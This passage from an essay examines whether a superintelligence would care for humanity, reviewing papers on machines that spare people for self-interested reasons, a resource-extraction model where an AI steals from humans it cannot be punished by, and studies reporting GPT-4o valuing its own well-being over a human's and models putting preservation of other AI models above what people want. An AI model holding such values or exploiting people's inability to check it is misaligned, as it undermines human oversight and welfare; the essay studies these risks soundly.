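where *h* is what it spends on us and *p* is what it spends on paperclips. The best choice is then to give us exactly the fraction *w* of everything. One part in a billion of the Sun's output is more than twice what the Earth receives, so we could live very comfortably.

Human behaviour doesn't fit either calculation neatly. People who care a little about hens often buy the cheapest eggs anyway, but many of them would also feed a hungry bird in the garden. Christiano's argument is strongest if we are like the bird and want something the greater mind can give without noticing the loss. If we have something it wants, slight care may do no more for us than it does for the hens. Such calculations don't help if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the greater mind would care about something other than us.

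### Two machines that would spare us

Two papers published in 2026 each describe a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best human minds) that might leave us alive, and even do us some good, for reasons of its own. The tests for telling care from disguised use show that neither machine would care much about us.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, asks what a superintelligence with feelings would think of human beings. He doesn't assume that intelligence makes a mind moral, and he has low confidence that morality rises with consciousness. He puts more hope in human experiences that a machine without a body might be unable to reproduce, such as enjoying a meal, watching a sunset or having one's heart broken. If the machine can't reproduce them, he expects it to "covet and value" our capacity for them.

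Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes a machine that gives human welfare no weight at all. Its goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc, which it can either buy from people or steal. If it steals, people can put up with the theft or use resources to punish it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the machine gains 10 from an unpunished theft and 6 from trade, but loses 5 if people punish it. People lose 4 if they put up with the theft and 3 if they punish it. They will punish a theft because they lose less that way. The machine can predict this, so it buys the zinc. If people lost 5 by punishing instead, they would put up with the theft, and the machine would steal.

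Thompson then considers cases where people have less power. If the machine is too strong to punish but people can move to a rival, it will take less in order to keep them. If they have nowhere to go, a patient machine still has a reason to leave them enough to go on producing, because it can take more from them later. He compares it to an autocrat who taxes his subjects without ruining them. Even a machine with no long-term stake in humanity cannot steal what people have not yet made, so if they threaten to produce only what they need to survive, it may do better to pay them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the machine nor leave it, and that the machine does not look ahead.

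| | Van Belle's machine | Thompson's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Would it value us once we were no longer useful? | Only until it could reproduce our experiences | No |
| Would a substitute do? | Yes, anyone with equally rich experiences | Yes, any cheaper source of zinc |
| Would it pay more than it got back? | Perhaps, as collectors do | No |
| Would it aim at our own good? | Not necessarily | No |

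Van Belle's machine might value human experience for its own sake, as a collector values butterflies, and go to great lengths to protect us. But heartbreak is among the things it covets, and a machine that prized heartbreak would have no reason to spare us any. Van Belle sees some of the danger. He observes that people value sharks for their fins and rhinoceroses for their horns, and that being valued has not helped either animal. Another of his principles is that a superintelligence unsure whether a lesser being can suffer would err on the side of protecting it. This is closer to care, because the machine would at least be responding to how things go for us. He admits, though, that he has no empirical evidence for any of his principles.

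Thompson argues only that people could survive under a machine that did not care about them, as they have often survived under rulers who felt nothing for them. That depends on our making something the machine cannot get more easily elsewhere. Horses were once secure in this way, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because tractors did the work for less. The horses that did best after that were mostly the ones whose owners were fond of them.

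### Evidence from language models

These disputes are about machines that don't yet exist, but researchers can already study the answers of existing AI systems. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore does not apply to them. He adds that an intelligence without values could not act intelligently in the real world, because it could not tell which of countless facts were relevant.

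Heylighen's second point shows that an intelligent mind needs some values to sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones, but valuing only paperclips would be enough for that. His first point is better, because a system that has learned from our writing is not a random choice from all possible minds. But our writing contains pork recipes as well as stories about loyal dogs, so a model that absorbed our values would also absorb our habits towards less capable creatures.

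In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure what models value by having them choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. The choices of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own well-being more than that of a middle-class American. Probably no one at OpenAI wanted either result, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers do not choose what training produces.

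*Speciesism in AI* (Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 1,003 items about discrimination against animals. The models usually recognised discriminatory statements but seldom condemned them. When they wrote freely, they often made excuses for harming farm animals but refused to do so for other animals. They also chose to save one human over several animals more often than people do. But when a story described an animal as more capable than a particular human, the models tended to save the animal, whereas most of the people in *Humans first* still saved the human. It would be a bad sign for us if a far more capable machine reasoned this way about itself and us.

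Answers like these are weak evidence about care. Many of the questions forced a choice, and a small change of wording can alter what a model picks. Companies also train their models to give acceptable answers, so a kind answer may show only what the company rewarded. We learn more about a man's care for his dog from whether he keeps it after losing his job than from his saying that he would never abandon it. Van Belle takes a 2026 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues to show that current models put the preservation of other AI models above what people want. That is closer to evidence from conduct, but it doesn't show whether anything in a model wants the other models to do well.

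*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes the Shepherd Test, in which observers watch how a capable AI treats weaker ones. One version puts a household robot in charge of a small cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down, and an artificial pet that sometimes needs to recharge. The household robot is rewarded only for how well the house runs. Observers would see whether it helps the others when it gains nothing by doing so, and whether it can justify what it does.

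To pass the test that Bouneffouf and colleagues propose, an AI must score high on using weaker agents, controlling them and preserving itself. Its score for care must fall between a lower and an upper limit, so an AI that cared too much would fail. The researchers want to find out when an AI begins to treat others as people treat animals, so for them a pass is partly a warning. A test meant to detect care would remove the upper limit. It would also replace the toy robots, because nothing is good or bad for a toy robot, and a machine that repairs one may only be keeping things in order. A better test would give the machine power over a creature that can suffer, but researchers would first have to decide whether it would be ethical to put the creature in that position.
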